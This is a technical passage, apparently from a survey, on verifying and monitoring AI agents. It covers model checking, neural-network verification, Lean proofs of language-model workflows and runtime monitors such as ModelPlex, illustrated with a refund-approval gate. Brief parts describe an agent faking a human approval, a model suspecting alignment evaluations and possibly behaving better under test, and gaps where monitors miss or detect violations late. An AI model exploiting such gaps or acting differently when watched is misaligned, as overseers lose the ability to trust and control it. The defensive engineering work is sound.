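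A changed agent may also move into parts of the model with little data. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that trained in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because no forklift was there the few times the robot used it. Delgrange proposes marking such routes as uncertified until the robot has collected more data. A simple way to apply this to the coding agent would be to show an estimate only when it is based on a minimum number of runs of the agent's current version, and to require human approval for commits until then.

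## What verification before deployment can prove about a learned agent

A monitor checks the runs an agent produces, and the sample of runs limits the accuracy of any model estimated from them. Verification before deployment aims for a proof that covers every behaviour of a model, including those nobody has observed. The model may be a program written as rules, a trained policy together with a description of its environment, a neural network on its own, or the plan a language model is supposed to follow. A proof about one of these may establish little about the others.

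### Searching every behaviour of an agent program

In languages such as AgentSpeak, a program describes an agent through its beliefs, its goals and its rules for choosing a plan. The model checker AJPF searches all executions of such a program, and MCMAS does the same for systems of several agents. MCMAS takes as input a file that fully describes the agents and their environment (Costantini, 2024, *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*).

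Suppose a shop places a small hand-written program, a gate, between its refund agent and the payment software. The language model can propose any refund at any time, but only the gate can execute one. A model of a single order needs three yes/no variables (requested, approved and refunded) and three moves:

| Move | Possible when |
|---|---|
| the customer requests a refund | not yet requested |
| a human approves it | requested, not yet approved |
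| the gate executes it | approved, not yet refunded |

The checker starts with all three variables false and tries every move from every state it reaches. It finds four states, and none contains a refund without an approval, so the gate never executes an unapproved refund in any run of this model. If the programmer had required only a request in the last row, the checker would have reached an unapproved refund after two moves and reported "request, refund" as a counterexample. The shop could also use this sequence as a test trace for its monitor.

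Properties can also concern what an agent believes or knows. In MCMAS, an agent knows that order 17 is approved if the order is approved in every reachable state that the agent cannot distinguish from the current one. If the agent sees only that a human approved something, it cannot distinguish "17 approved" from "18 approved", so it does not know which order was approved. The shop can find this gap before it records any runs. Beliefs are weaker than knowledge because they can be false. An agent that provably refunds only orders it believes to be approved will still make wrong refunds if somebody gives it a false approval.

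Costantini notes that developers usually have to rewrite an agent in the model checker's language, at least partly by hand, with no guarantee that the result is correct. AJPF reduces this risk by running the agent program itself. But neither tool can extract rules from a trained neural network, so for a learned agent they are mainly useful for checking the conventional software around it. The proof about the gate holds regardless of the language model's output, provided the payment software accepts calls only from the gate.

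### State explosion

Each yes/no variable doubles the number of possible states. Twenty variables give 2²⁰ states, or about a million, and forty give about a trillion. At a million states per second, a checker would need about one second for twenty variables and almost 13 days for forty. This growth is called state explosion. Ignoring unreachable states lowers the count, but it can still grow exponentially. In the gate's model, each order has four reachable states instead of eight, but ten orders together still have 4¹⁰, or about a million, and twenty have about a trillion.

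Model checkers therefore avoid visiting states one by one where they can. A formula such as "order 17 is approved" can represent half of all combinations, and Costantini describes an approach that translates the agents and the property into such formulas and passes them to a solver. Storm, the model checker that AgentGuard uses, can build a model as it goes and explore only the parts most relevant to the property, according to *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025).

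More simply, the shop can check one order and argue that the result holds for all of them, because one order's refund never depends on another's. The argument fails if the orders share something, such as a daily limit on refunds, so somebody has to check whether they do.

### A trained policy in a model of its environment

A model checker can include a reinforcement learner's trained policy in the model it checks. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects Storm to a standard training environment. Developers describe the environment as a Markov decision process, train a policy in it, and then have Storm query the policy while it builds the model. The developers specify the environment's probabilities and the tool reads the agent's choices from the network, whereas AgentGuard estimates its probabilities from recorded runs.

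COOL-MC originally treated every policy as if it always took its most likely action. Many trained policies choose at random, for example "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extend the method to such policies:

1. Starting from the initial state, the program asks the policy for the probability of each action.
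2. It adds every action with a probability above zero to the model, along with the states the action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state.
3. It combines the policy's probabilities with those of the environment.
4. Storm calculates the probability that the property holds.

The third step uses the formula

P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′)

where the sum runs over all actions a, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that a then leads to s′. If "up" leads from A to B with probability 0.2, and "down" never does, the agent moves from A to B with probability 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06.

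Gross and Spieker tested the method on simplified games. In Freeway a chicken crosses a busy road, in Crazy Climber a player climbs a wall while objects fall, and in Avoidance an agent dodges two moving obstacles.

| Property | Likeliest actions only | Actual policy | Environment without the policy | States | Time for the actual policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses safely | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 496 | 11 s |
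| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40,960 | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 15,625 | 1,325 s |

The Crazy Climber result shows how misleading the shortcut can be. The player never collides if it always takes the most likely action, but the policy as trained is certain to collide eventually. This is probably because the property has no time limit, and even a 0.1% risk at every step makes a collision certain over unlimited steps. Over 100 steps, the same risk would add up to only about 10%. A property with a time limit, as in Avoidance, is therefore more informative for an agent with a limited task.

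The column for the environment without the policy gives only an upper bound. In Freeway, some sequence of actions gets the chicken across, but this policy succeeds about 70% of the time. In training, the policy's average reward over 100 episodes was 0.78, which corresponds to a 78% success rate because a successful crossing earns one point. An average over 100 episodes can easily be off by eight percentage points, and an exact calculation avoids this sampling error.

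The method works with networks of any size because it queries the policy without analysing the network's internals. These queries seem to take most of the time. For Crazy Climber, Storm built and checked the environment alone, with the same 40,960 states, in 0.4 seconds. The method requires a finite set of states and actions, and a policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. A language-model agent reads everything that has happened so far, so its "current state" would have to include the whole text, and there are far too many possible texts to search.

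### A network's outputs over a range of inputs

Other tools analyse the network itself and try to prove statements such as "for every input in this range, the output stays below 5". The usual method calculates bounds on the output and splits the range if the bounds are too loose. Sampling cannot prove such a statement, because the range contains infinitely many inputs.

Suppose a small network has an input x between 0 and 2, two neurons a = max(0, x + 1) and b = max(0, x), and the output y = a − b. The property to prove is that y is never negative. Over the whole range, a lies between 1 and 3 and b between 0 and 2. These bounds show only that y lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3, which does not prove the property, even though y is always 1. The verifier can prove it for every input by splitting the range at x = 1. If x lies between 0 and 1, a is at least 1 and b is at most 1, so y cannot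 be negative. If x lies between 1 and 2, a is at least 2 and b is at most 2, so again y cannot be negative.

Real networks may need a huge number of such splits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 tools on standard hardware with a time limit for each case. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates tighter bounds than in the example, on graphics processors, and also splits the range. Its results include:

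| Benchmark | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: turn advice for aircraft | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cersyve: safety of control systems | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| safeNLP: classifying sentences | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100: classifying images | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Challenging Certified Training: classifying images | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Whole regular track | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

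Verification has improved on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that recommend turns to keep aircraft from colliding. Each network has 300 neurons. Early verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. In 47 of those cases, the tools proved that the network can break the property being checked.

A developer can't infer from the overall success rate of 94% how likely a new network is to be verifiable, because the proposers of several benchmarks removed easy cases and others constructed artificial ones to test the verifiers. Verifiability also depends on the network's size, its structure and the range of inputs. While preparing the hardest image benchmark, the researchers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 cases, and it failed to settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each.

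A proof about a network's outputs doesn't establish what happens after the network produces them. Even if an aircraft network always recommends the correct turn, the pilot may react late. The cersyve benchmark builds the system's dynamics and control policy into the network under test, so the properties to be verified concern whether the system stays within its safety limits from any state in a bounded region. The benchmark's systems have only two to six state variables.

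Such a proof may cover only a small part of a language system, as in the safeNLP benchmark. There, a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. For each original sentence, the researchers generated paraphrases, converted them to numbers, and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The proof covers the small network's behavior at every point in this box, but it doesn't cover the language model. A paraphrase the researchers did not generate may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence.

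Eight of the thirteen verifiers in the competition gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. The winner gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require proofs that another program can check. They also point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the result may differ in practice when a case is very close to the limit.

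### Checking the plan of a language-model agent

None of these methods can yet prove much about a large language model directly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, instead check the workflow, the written plan that determines which step the model carries out next and what information it receives. They use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In their framework, each step of the workflow has conditions that must hold before it and conditions that should hold after it. A refund workflow could look like this:

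| Step | Required before | Expected after |
|---|---|---|
| look up the order | order number known | order status known |
| ask a human | order status known | approval for this order recorded |
| refund the order | approval for this order recorded | order refunded |

Lean can prove that every step is reachable, that no step reads a variable that hasn't been written, and that earlier steps establish the conditions each step requires. If somebody deletes the second row, the proof fails because nothing establishes the approval. The framework can also find less obvious errors. In one programming workflow, the instructions referred to earlier results, but each step ran without access to the conversation so far, so a step meant to verify a repair lacked the evidence it needed.

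The proof depends on an assumption that Wang and colleagues call *LLMExec*: if the conditions before a step hold, the language model can produce a result that satisfies the conditions after it. Success is therefore possible but not guaranteed. If a workflow has ten steps and the model succeeds at each with 95% probability, independently of the others, it completes all ten about 60% of the time. In the refund workflow, the model might write "approved" itself without asking the human. The proof would remain valid, but its assumption would be false. Lean4Agent can check the assumption on recorded runs, but this is runtime verification, and some of the checks rely on another language model's judgment.

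A language model also translates the plain-English instructions into formal conditions. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 of these conditions and found 36 errors (2.5%), most of them conditions that were too permissive. Correcting the errors didn't change the verdict on any of the 12 workflows, but a workflow with stricter safety requirements might depend on a condition that was too permissive.

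To test whether the proofs are useful, the researchers had five language models carry out workflows that had passed or failed verification. On 50 hard programming problems, the models solved 58% with the workflows that passed and 43% with those that failed. On questions about research papers, they answered 37% and 28% correctly. Each group contained only three workflows per task, so part of the difference could come from which workflows were chosen. A repair experiment provides better evidence. After the researchers gave a workflow the access to the conversation that it had lacked, its success rate rose from 52% to 62% with one model and from 48% to 60% with another. Verification evidently helps to find bad workflows, but the models still failed on about four in ten programming problems when using verified ones.

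### Wrong models and retrained policies

Any such proof shows only that the property holds if the model is correct. The gate's model, for example, assumes that the payment software pays once per call. If that software repeats a call after a network error, a customer may receive the money twice, even though the proof is correct. The verified versions of Freeway and Crazy Climber also simplify the original games. Monitors can check some of these assumptions during operation. ModelPlex, for example, derives monitors from proofs, and trace expressions can be used for both monitoring and model checking.

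A proof about a policy doesn't apply to a retrained version, even if the two behave almost identically. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a small change, such as fine-tuning one component, can invalidate an analysis of the whole system. Repeating the proof may be practical if updates are rare. The Crazy Climber proof took 22 minutes, which is acceptable for a monthly update but not for an agent that changes its policy at every step.

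ScenicProver reduces this work by dividing a system into components, each with its own contract. A contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee. For each contract, developers can provide a proof in Lean, results from simulated tests, or an assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. ScenicProver combines this evidence and records what each guarantee depends on. After an update, developers have to recheck only the components that changed.

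In the researchers' example, an emergency braking system measures the distance to the car in front with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three measurements. The radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera uses a neural network, and its accuracy is not guaranteed. If the true distance is 50 metres, and the radar measures 49 and the laser 51, the median is within a metre of the true distance whatever the camera measures. When the conditions for the radar and the laser are met, the proof therefore still holds after the camera's network is retrained. The developers can then concentrate their simulated tests on rain, snow and narrow vehicles. With the same computing budget, this gave a stronger guarantee than testing the system as a whole.

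### Agents that learn new rules

Costantini argues that checks made in advance cannot be enough for some agents. Such checks can show whether a given set of rules guarantees the desired behaviour, but an agent that learns may acquire new rules, goals and plans afterwards, and its designers cannot foresee everything it will encounter. Repeating the check after each learning step may be difficult or impossible. Systems that other agents can join or leave have the same problem, because nobody knows in advance which agents will take part.

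Her solution is for agents to check themselves while they run. It has two main parts:

- Before the agent acts, special rules allow or block the action depending on the context and the agent's role. Shooting an opponent may be acceptable in a video game, for instance, but not in reality.
- At regular intervals, the agent tests conditions over time and tries to repair any violation. One such condition requires an office to stay between 19 and 21 degrees from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. The agent checks every ten minutes and, if necessary, adjusts the temperature with the cheapest available source of energy.

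The agent can also inspect its own goals and drop one that its designer did not specify or its user did not approve. This works for the logic-based agents Costantini studies, whose goals are explicit entries in a program, but a language model has no such list. Putting the checks inside the agent is also risky if learning can change them, so the learning process should have no access to that part of the program.

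Costantini's argument is convincing for properties that depend on what the agent has learned, but less so for fixed limits on its actions. In one of her examples, an agent replenishes and uses a resource whose stock must never fall below a threshold. She considers verification in advance hardly applicable because the number of possible sequences of actions is unlimited. But suppose the threshold is 20 units, the stock starts above it, and a gate permits a withdrawal only if at least 20 units will remain. Deliveries only increase the stock, so by induction it never falls below 20, however long the sequence is and whatever the agent learns. The proof needs only an accurate record of the stock and a gate that controls every withdrawal.

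The gate also avoids a weakness of periodic checks. If the stock is 25 and the agent withdraws 10 units between two checks, the stock is already too low by the next check. Costantini acknowledges this and recommends more frequent checks or a higher threshold.

COOL-MC supports a similar approach for reinforcement learners. It can calculate bounds for a "permissive" policy, which allows several actions in each state. If the worst case is acceptable, so is any policy that keeps to the permitted actions, including one that is still learning. The designers still have to know the limit in advance and express it in terms of actions the gate can detect. A limit on refunds is easy to express this way, but a requirement to treat customers fairly is not. An agent that does nothing would satisfy most such limits. Costantini herself recommends combining advance verification with runtime checks.

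### Proof and monitoring compared

| | Verification before deployment | Runtime verification |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | every behaviour of the model, or every input in a given range | the runs the monitor reads |
| Model needed | the agent program, policy or network, and usually the environment | usually none of the agent; a definition of the trace and reliable instrumentation |
| Properties it can settle | safety, liveness and probabilities in a model small enough to check; a network's outputs over a range | violations of safety properties; "eventually" properties once the event occurs, a deadline passes or the run ends |
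| After an update | developers repeat the proof, unless it holds for any policy | the monitor continues, but earlier runs without violations are evidence only about the old policy |
| Cost | high and hard to predict before release, none during use | usually low per event, but it continues as long as the agent runs |
| Can harm precede the verdict? | no, if developers wait for the proof before release; harm is still possible later if the model is wrong | yes, unless the monitor checks each action before the software executes it |

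Model checking and runtime monitoring differ most on liveness properties. A model checker can confirm that every request will eventually receive an answer, which a monitor cannot do while a run is unfinished. The checker examines every cycle in a finite model to see whether the agent could stay in it forever without answering.

### Testing before release

Testing before deployment resembles monitoring more than proof. Testers run the agent in selected situations, record the traces and check them, often with the same monitor they will use after deployment. They can create dangerous situations without harming anyone. But the results cover only the runs they tried, and as Costantini notes, nobody can identify every critical scenario in advance.

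Testers can use runs without violations to calculate an upper bound on how often an agent violates a property. If the agent violates the property with probability p per run, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%, so after 3,000 runs without a violation, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. For a shop with 10,000 refunds a day, this would still allow up to ten violations daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a violation.

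The bound applies only to the same policy under the same conditions, so the count restarts after retraining. Customers may also make requests that the testers never tried, and attackers will look for those requests. For language models, being tested may itself be a condition that differs from use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, even three million clean runs may be weak evidence of how it behaves in use. The proof about the refund gate doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every call the model could make.

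## Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

The proof about the refund gate assumes that the payment software pays once per call. The shop can't prove this about another company's software, but it can watch for a second payment. The same approach suits many agents. Before deployment, developers prove that the agent behaves well in every environment that meets certain assumptions. During operation, a monitor checks those assumptions. An alarm means that the proof no longer covers the run, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

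### One expression for the model and the monitor

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, apply this idea to a cruise control program, which AJPF can check directly. The program receives four beliefs from its sensors: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is braking, and that the driver is accelerating. Without assumptions about the environment, the checker has to try all 16 combinations whenever the program reads its sensors. The researchers assume that the driver never uses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which leaves ten combinations. Their method has five steps:

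1. Developers write the assumptions as a trace expression, a formula that describes a set of permitted event sequences.
2. They translate the expression into a Java model of the environment, which generates the permitted combinations of beliefs after each action.
3. AJPF checks the agent program in this model.
4. If the proof succeeds, a monitor uses the same expression to check every change of belief and every action in the running system.
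5. If an event doesn't fit the expression, developers who are still testing revise the assumption and repeat the proof. After deployment, a human or a failsafe system takes over.

The event `bel(safe)` means that the belief "safe" appears, and `not_bel(safe)` that it disappears. In slightly simplified form, the assumption about safe acceleration is:

```
Unsafe = (bel(safe) : Safe)
       ∨ (not_bel(safe) : Unsafe) ∨ (not_bel(accel) : Unsafe)

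Safe   = (bel(accel) : Accel) ∨ (not_bel(safe) : Unsafe)
       ∨ (bel(safe) : Safe) ∨ (not_bel(accel) : Safe)

Accel  = (not_bel(accel) : Safe)
       ∨ (bel(accel) : Accel) ∨ (bel(safe) : Accel)
```

The colon means that the next event must match the left side and the rest of the trace must match the right side. The sign ∨ means that the trace can match either side. The monitor starts in `Unsafe` and moves to another expression with each event. `Unsafe` has no option that begins with `bel(accel)`, so a driver who accelerates on an unsafe road violates the assumption.

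`Accel` has no option for `not_bel(safe)` either. If another car cuts in while the driver is accelerating, the monitor reports a violation before the driver can react. The formal assumption is stronger than its English version, and real drivers would probably violate it often.

Other operators combine expressions. With ∧, a trace must satisfy both expressions. A vertical bar interleaves the events of two expressions in any order, and a dot puts one expression after another. The expression ϑ ≫ τ applies τ only to events of type ϑ, so the rule above can ignore brake events. Trace expressions can also describe some patterns that linear temporal logic can't, such as a rover that collects any number of samples and then puts down the same number.

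The method works only if the Java model contains every trace that the monitor accepts. Otherwise a run could pass the monitor even though AJPF never checked that behaviour. The model formula printed in the 2018 paper doesn't meet this requirement. It requires exactly one of two incompatible beliefs, instead of at most one, so the model would omit the case where a driver touches neither pedal. A later version of the formula avoids this error. Ferrando and colleagues leave a general proof that the model and the expression agree to future work.

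### A driver who breaks the assumption

The researchers checked the following property, in which B stands for "the car believes":

□(B(safe) → □♦(B(safe) ∨ B(braking)))

AJPF proved that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe so again or be braking. The proof took 1,677 states and about 8 minutes with the two assumptions, and 4,906 states and 31 minutes without them. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (2018), a shorter paper by Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, reports a similar reduction, from 949 states to 355.

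The original program overrode a driver who accelerated on an unsafe road. The researchers changed it so that the driver could override the program instead. After this change, the property was still true under the assumptions but false without them, because a driver who keeps accelerating can prevent the car from ever braking. In a motorway simulator, the researchers then accelerated in unsafe conditions and were able to cause a crash. The monitor logged a violation when they accelerated, but nothing in this experiment took control of the car from the driver.

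A violation isn't always dangerous. Pressing both pedals may do no harm, but the monitor reports it because nobody has proved what the program does in that case.

### A language for assumptions

Trace expressions proved hard to use for people without training in formal methods. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, therefore introduce EAASL (Environment Assumptions for Autonomous Systems Language) and a compiler that turns it into trace expressions. It has three kinds of constraint:

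| Kind | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| when | `when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe` | the second belief holds for as long as the first does |
| before | `car believes driver_accelerates before believing at_speed_limit` | the first belief appears earlier, but needn't last |
| cause | `the action control_mast(open) causes curiosity to believe mast(open)` | the belief follows the action |

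An assumption that is easy to read can still be wrong. The second example assumes that the car can reach the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated, but a car with cruise control can also accelerate by itself. If it reached the limit that way, the monitor would correctly raise an alarm, even though the run is ordinary, because the proof doesn't cover it. EAASL can express what the researchers probably meant: `car performs accelerate before believing at_speed_limit`.

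Their second case study simulates the Mars rover Curiosity, which patrols four points and moves its arm and camera mast on the way.

| Agent | States without assumptions | States with | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 7,378 | 2,947 | 12 min 7 s | 4 min 33 s |
| Rover | ran out of memory | 10,438 | – | 51 s |

The rover's proof depended on its assumptions, one of which was that the mast always opens on command. When the researchers blocked the mast in the simulation, the monitor detected the violation only when the rover carried out its next action, turning its wheels, because the belief `mast(open)` could still have arrived until then. The monitor took 0.5 to 0.7 milliseconds per event on average, regardless of the trace's length.

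Both agents are hand-written programs that don't learn. The method best suits learning systems in which the learned part, such as an image classifier that judges whether the road is safe, only supplies beliefs, and a program with readable rules makes the decisions.

### When events are missing

Ordinary trace expressions cannot handle lost events. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) adds probabilities to handle them. In its example, ground control sends a rover a message every 30 minutes. While the rover acts autonomously, the message is "ping" with probability 0.9, "maximum speed" with 0.05, "stop" with 0.03 and "low speed" with 0.02. If no message arrives, the monitor records a gap and keeps all four possible states with these probabilities.

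Suppose the next message is "keep", which the protocol doesn't allow in autonomous mode. Then the lost message can't have been a ping, unless "keep" breaks the protocol. The other three states remain, with a total probability of 0.1. The monitor doesn't scale this up to 1, because a violation is still possible.

In the researchers' 2022 version, the probabilities were part of the expression. Now they form a separate list, so developers can add them to an existing expression without rewriting it. The monitor can count only the uncertainty from gaps, as it does here. It can also multiply by the probability of each observed event to get the likelihood of the whole sequence. Each gap must stand for exactly one event, and the number of possible states can grow rapidly as gaps accumulate. Ancona and colleagues provide proof-of-concept code but no measurements.

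### Deriving the monitor from the verified model

With EAASL, developers have to think of the assumptions themselves. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, instead derive the monitor's conditions from the verified model, using a theorem prover. Their method is for software that controls a physical process, such as the water level x in a tank that holds at most m. At least every ε seconds, a controller measures the level and chooses a flow f, which is negative when the tank drains. The model permits the flows

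−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

and assumes that the level changes at exactly the rate f. Before the next decision, the level can rise by at most f · ε, which is no more than m − x, so the tank never overflows. The level can't fall below zero because an empty tank has nothing left to drain.

A monitor that only checked whether x ≤ m would report a violation after the tank had overflowed. ModelPlex checks whether the model could have produced the latest step. It starts from the formula

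⟨α⟩(x = x⁺)

which is true if at least one run of the model α leads from the old values x to the new values x⁺. Evaluating this directly would mean solving differential equations during operation. The prover therefore simplifies it in advance to plain arithmetic, and also proves that the simplification is correct. For the tank, the result is:

- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x_old)/ε
- x_new = x_old + f · t
- x_old ≥ 0, x_new ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

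Here t is the time since the last decision. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and contains 8, and the controller decides every 4 seconds. The highest permitted flow is (10 − 8)/4 = 0.5 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.5 and the sensor measures 9 litres after 4 seconds, the second condition fails because the level should be 10. A leak could explain the difference. In practice the condition needs some tolerance because sensors and models are inexact.

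ModelPlex produces three monitors from such conditions:

| Monitor | What it checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| controller monitor | whether the model permits the chosen action | before the action takes effect |
| model monitor | whether the model can explain the new measurements | at the next measurement |
| prediction monitor | whether the next state would be safe even if reality differed from the model by a stated amount | before the action takes effect |

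The prediction monitor is necessary because the model monitor can be too late. If rain adds 0.1 litres per second to the permitted 0.5, the tank would have to hold 10.4 litres after 4 seconds, so it overflows before the next measurement. A prediction monitor that allows for this much rain would permit a flow of at most 0.4 litres per second, and the level would not exceed 10 litres.

### Learning within proved limits

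The controller monitor doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its actions, so the controller can be a policy that is still learning. Fulton and Platzer used this in 2018 for a method called Justified Speculative Control. As *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, their model attaches a condition to each action:

?P₁; a := A ∪ ?P₂; a := −B

The agent may accelerate at rate A if P₁ holds, or brake at rate B if P₂ holds. The sign ∪ means the model allows either choice. The proof covers every sequence of permitted actions, so developers need not repeat it after an update as long as the controller monitor still filters every action.

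Fulton and Platzer also use a model monitor, which detects when the environment stops behaving as the model predicts. From then on, P₁ and P₂ may no longer separate safe actions from unsafe ones. Fulton and Platzer then use the monitor as a reward signal, which can encourage the learner to return to situations the model covers but can't guarantee that it will get there safely.

### What holds while the monitor reports no violation

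*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, states exactly what ModelPlex guarantees. If a state meets the initial conditions of the proof, and the monitor confirms that the model allows a transition from it to a second state, then the second state has the proved safety property. Applying this step by step covers every measured state up to the present, provided the measurements are correct.

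The guarantee covers the time between measurements only if the difference between model and reality has a known limit and the measurements are at most ε apart. It covers the next state only if the same limit holds and the prediction monitor has accepted the current action. Mitsch and Platzer point out that without any such limit, nothing about the future can be guaranteed.

If a monitor built from a trace expression raises no alarm, the recorded events fit the assumptions. If the Java model contains every trace that fits the assumptions, and the running program is the one that AJPF checked, the agent has not broken any proved safety property so far. An "eventually" property, like the one about braking, also requires the assumptions to hold in the future. The braking property concerns only the car's beliefs, which may be false.

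### From one run back to the model

Monitoring can also help answer a model-checking question. In *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, Ferrando and Malvone (2022) ask whether a group of agents has a strategy that achieves a goal whatever the other agents do. If agents see only part of the system but remember the past, no algorithm can answer this question for every model. Their procedure model-checks parts of the model in which the agents can see everything, and monitors the rest of the property on an actual run.

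Suppose two robots have to carry a table through a door. Ferrando and Malvone prove two results about what one run shows:

| Verdict on the run | What follows for the model | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| satisfied | all agents together can achieve the goal | one robot can ensure it alone |
| violated | the goal isn't guaranteed regardless of what the agents do | the robots can't succeed next time |

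Their main theorem makes the stronger claim that a violation means even all the agents together can't achieve the goal. This step of the proof is wrong because a goal that isn't inevitable may still be possible. For example, robots that drop a table on one attempt may still carry it through the door on another. Engineers should rely only on the weaker result listed in the table.

The model also has no element of chance. If success depends on the wind, the wind has to be modelled as an agent, so "all agents together can achieve the goal" can be true even when the goal requires favourable weather. The procedure returned "satisfied" or "violated" in more than 80% of cases on randomly generated models, with 10,000 models for each level of visibility. No collection of realistic models was available for a better test.

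### What can still go wrong

Some assumptions can be violated without leaving evidence in the trace. If an image classifier mistakes a dangerous road for a safe one, the monitor receives `bel(safe)` and reports no violation. An engineer can find such gaps by deliberately breaking each assumption in a simulator, as Ferrando and colleagues did with the mast. If the monitor doesn't report the violation, the system needs another sensor, or the developers need a proof that doesn't rely on the assumption.

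The same tests show whether an alarm comes too late. For each fault, the engineer records when it began, when the alarm came, and the last moment the fallback could have prevented harm. A rover that waits after a failed mast command never triggers the alarm, because the monitor detects the failure only at the next action. A time limit for the mast would solve this. EAASL has no time limits, although a timed version of trace expressions exists.

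Even a timely alarm is of little use without a safe fallback. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), a fallback can correct a violation if the system can discard or undo the action before it has lasting physical effects. For example, a gate can stop a refund before the money leaves the account, but not after. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) notes that tools like ModelPlex require the user to specify a fallback for each case. Braking is always permitted in that paper's train example, but an aircraft in flight has no equally simple option.

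Engineers can use the prover to show that at least one action is permitted in every state the system can safely reach. This requires a separate proof because a run of the model ends when no action's condition holds, so a controller with no permitted actions would pass the safety proof vacuously. The water tank passes this additional check, since a flow of zero is permitted whenever the level is between 0 and m. The proof doesn't show that the real valve will close, so engineers also need to test the fallback on the equipment.

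Finally, the trace metamodel may lack a term that the proof uses. The refund agent's metamodel has tool calls but no payments, so a monitor can't check whether the payment software pays once per call. The shop could add a class `Payment`, a kind of event with a reference `call` to the tool call that caused it, and write:

```
context Trace inv paidOnce:
  self.events->selectByKind(Payment)->isUnique(p | p.call)
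```

The condition fails if two payments refer to the same call. If an engineer writes the condition before adding the `Payment` class, the OCL tool rejects it because the class is undefined. Writing every assumption in OCL before deployment is therefore an easy way to find missing terms. The payment records should come from the bank or payment provider, since the agent's own software has data only about the call.

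An OCL tool can't detect a field that has the right name but the wrong meaning. In the refund trace, `time` records when the agent issues a call. A proof that assumes customers receive their money within a day needs the time of the payment instead. To catch such errors, the engineer can list every quantity in the proof next to the field that records it, with its unit and the time it is measured.
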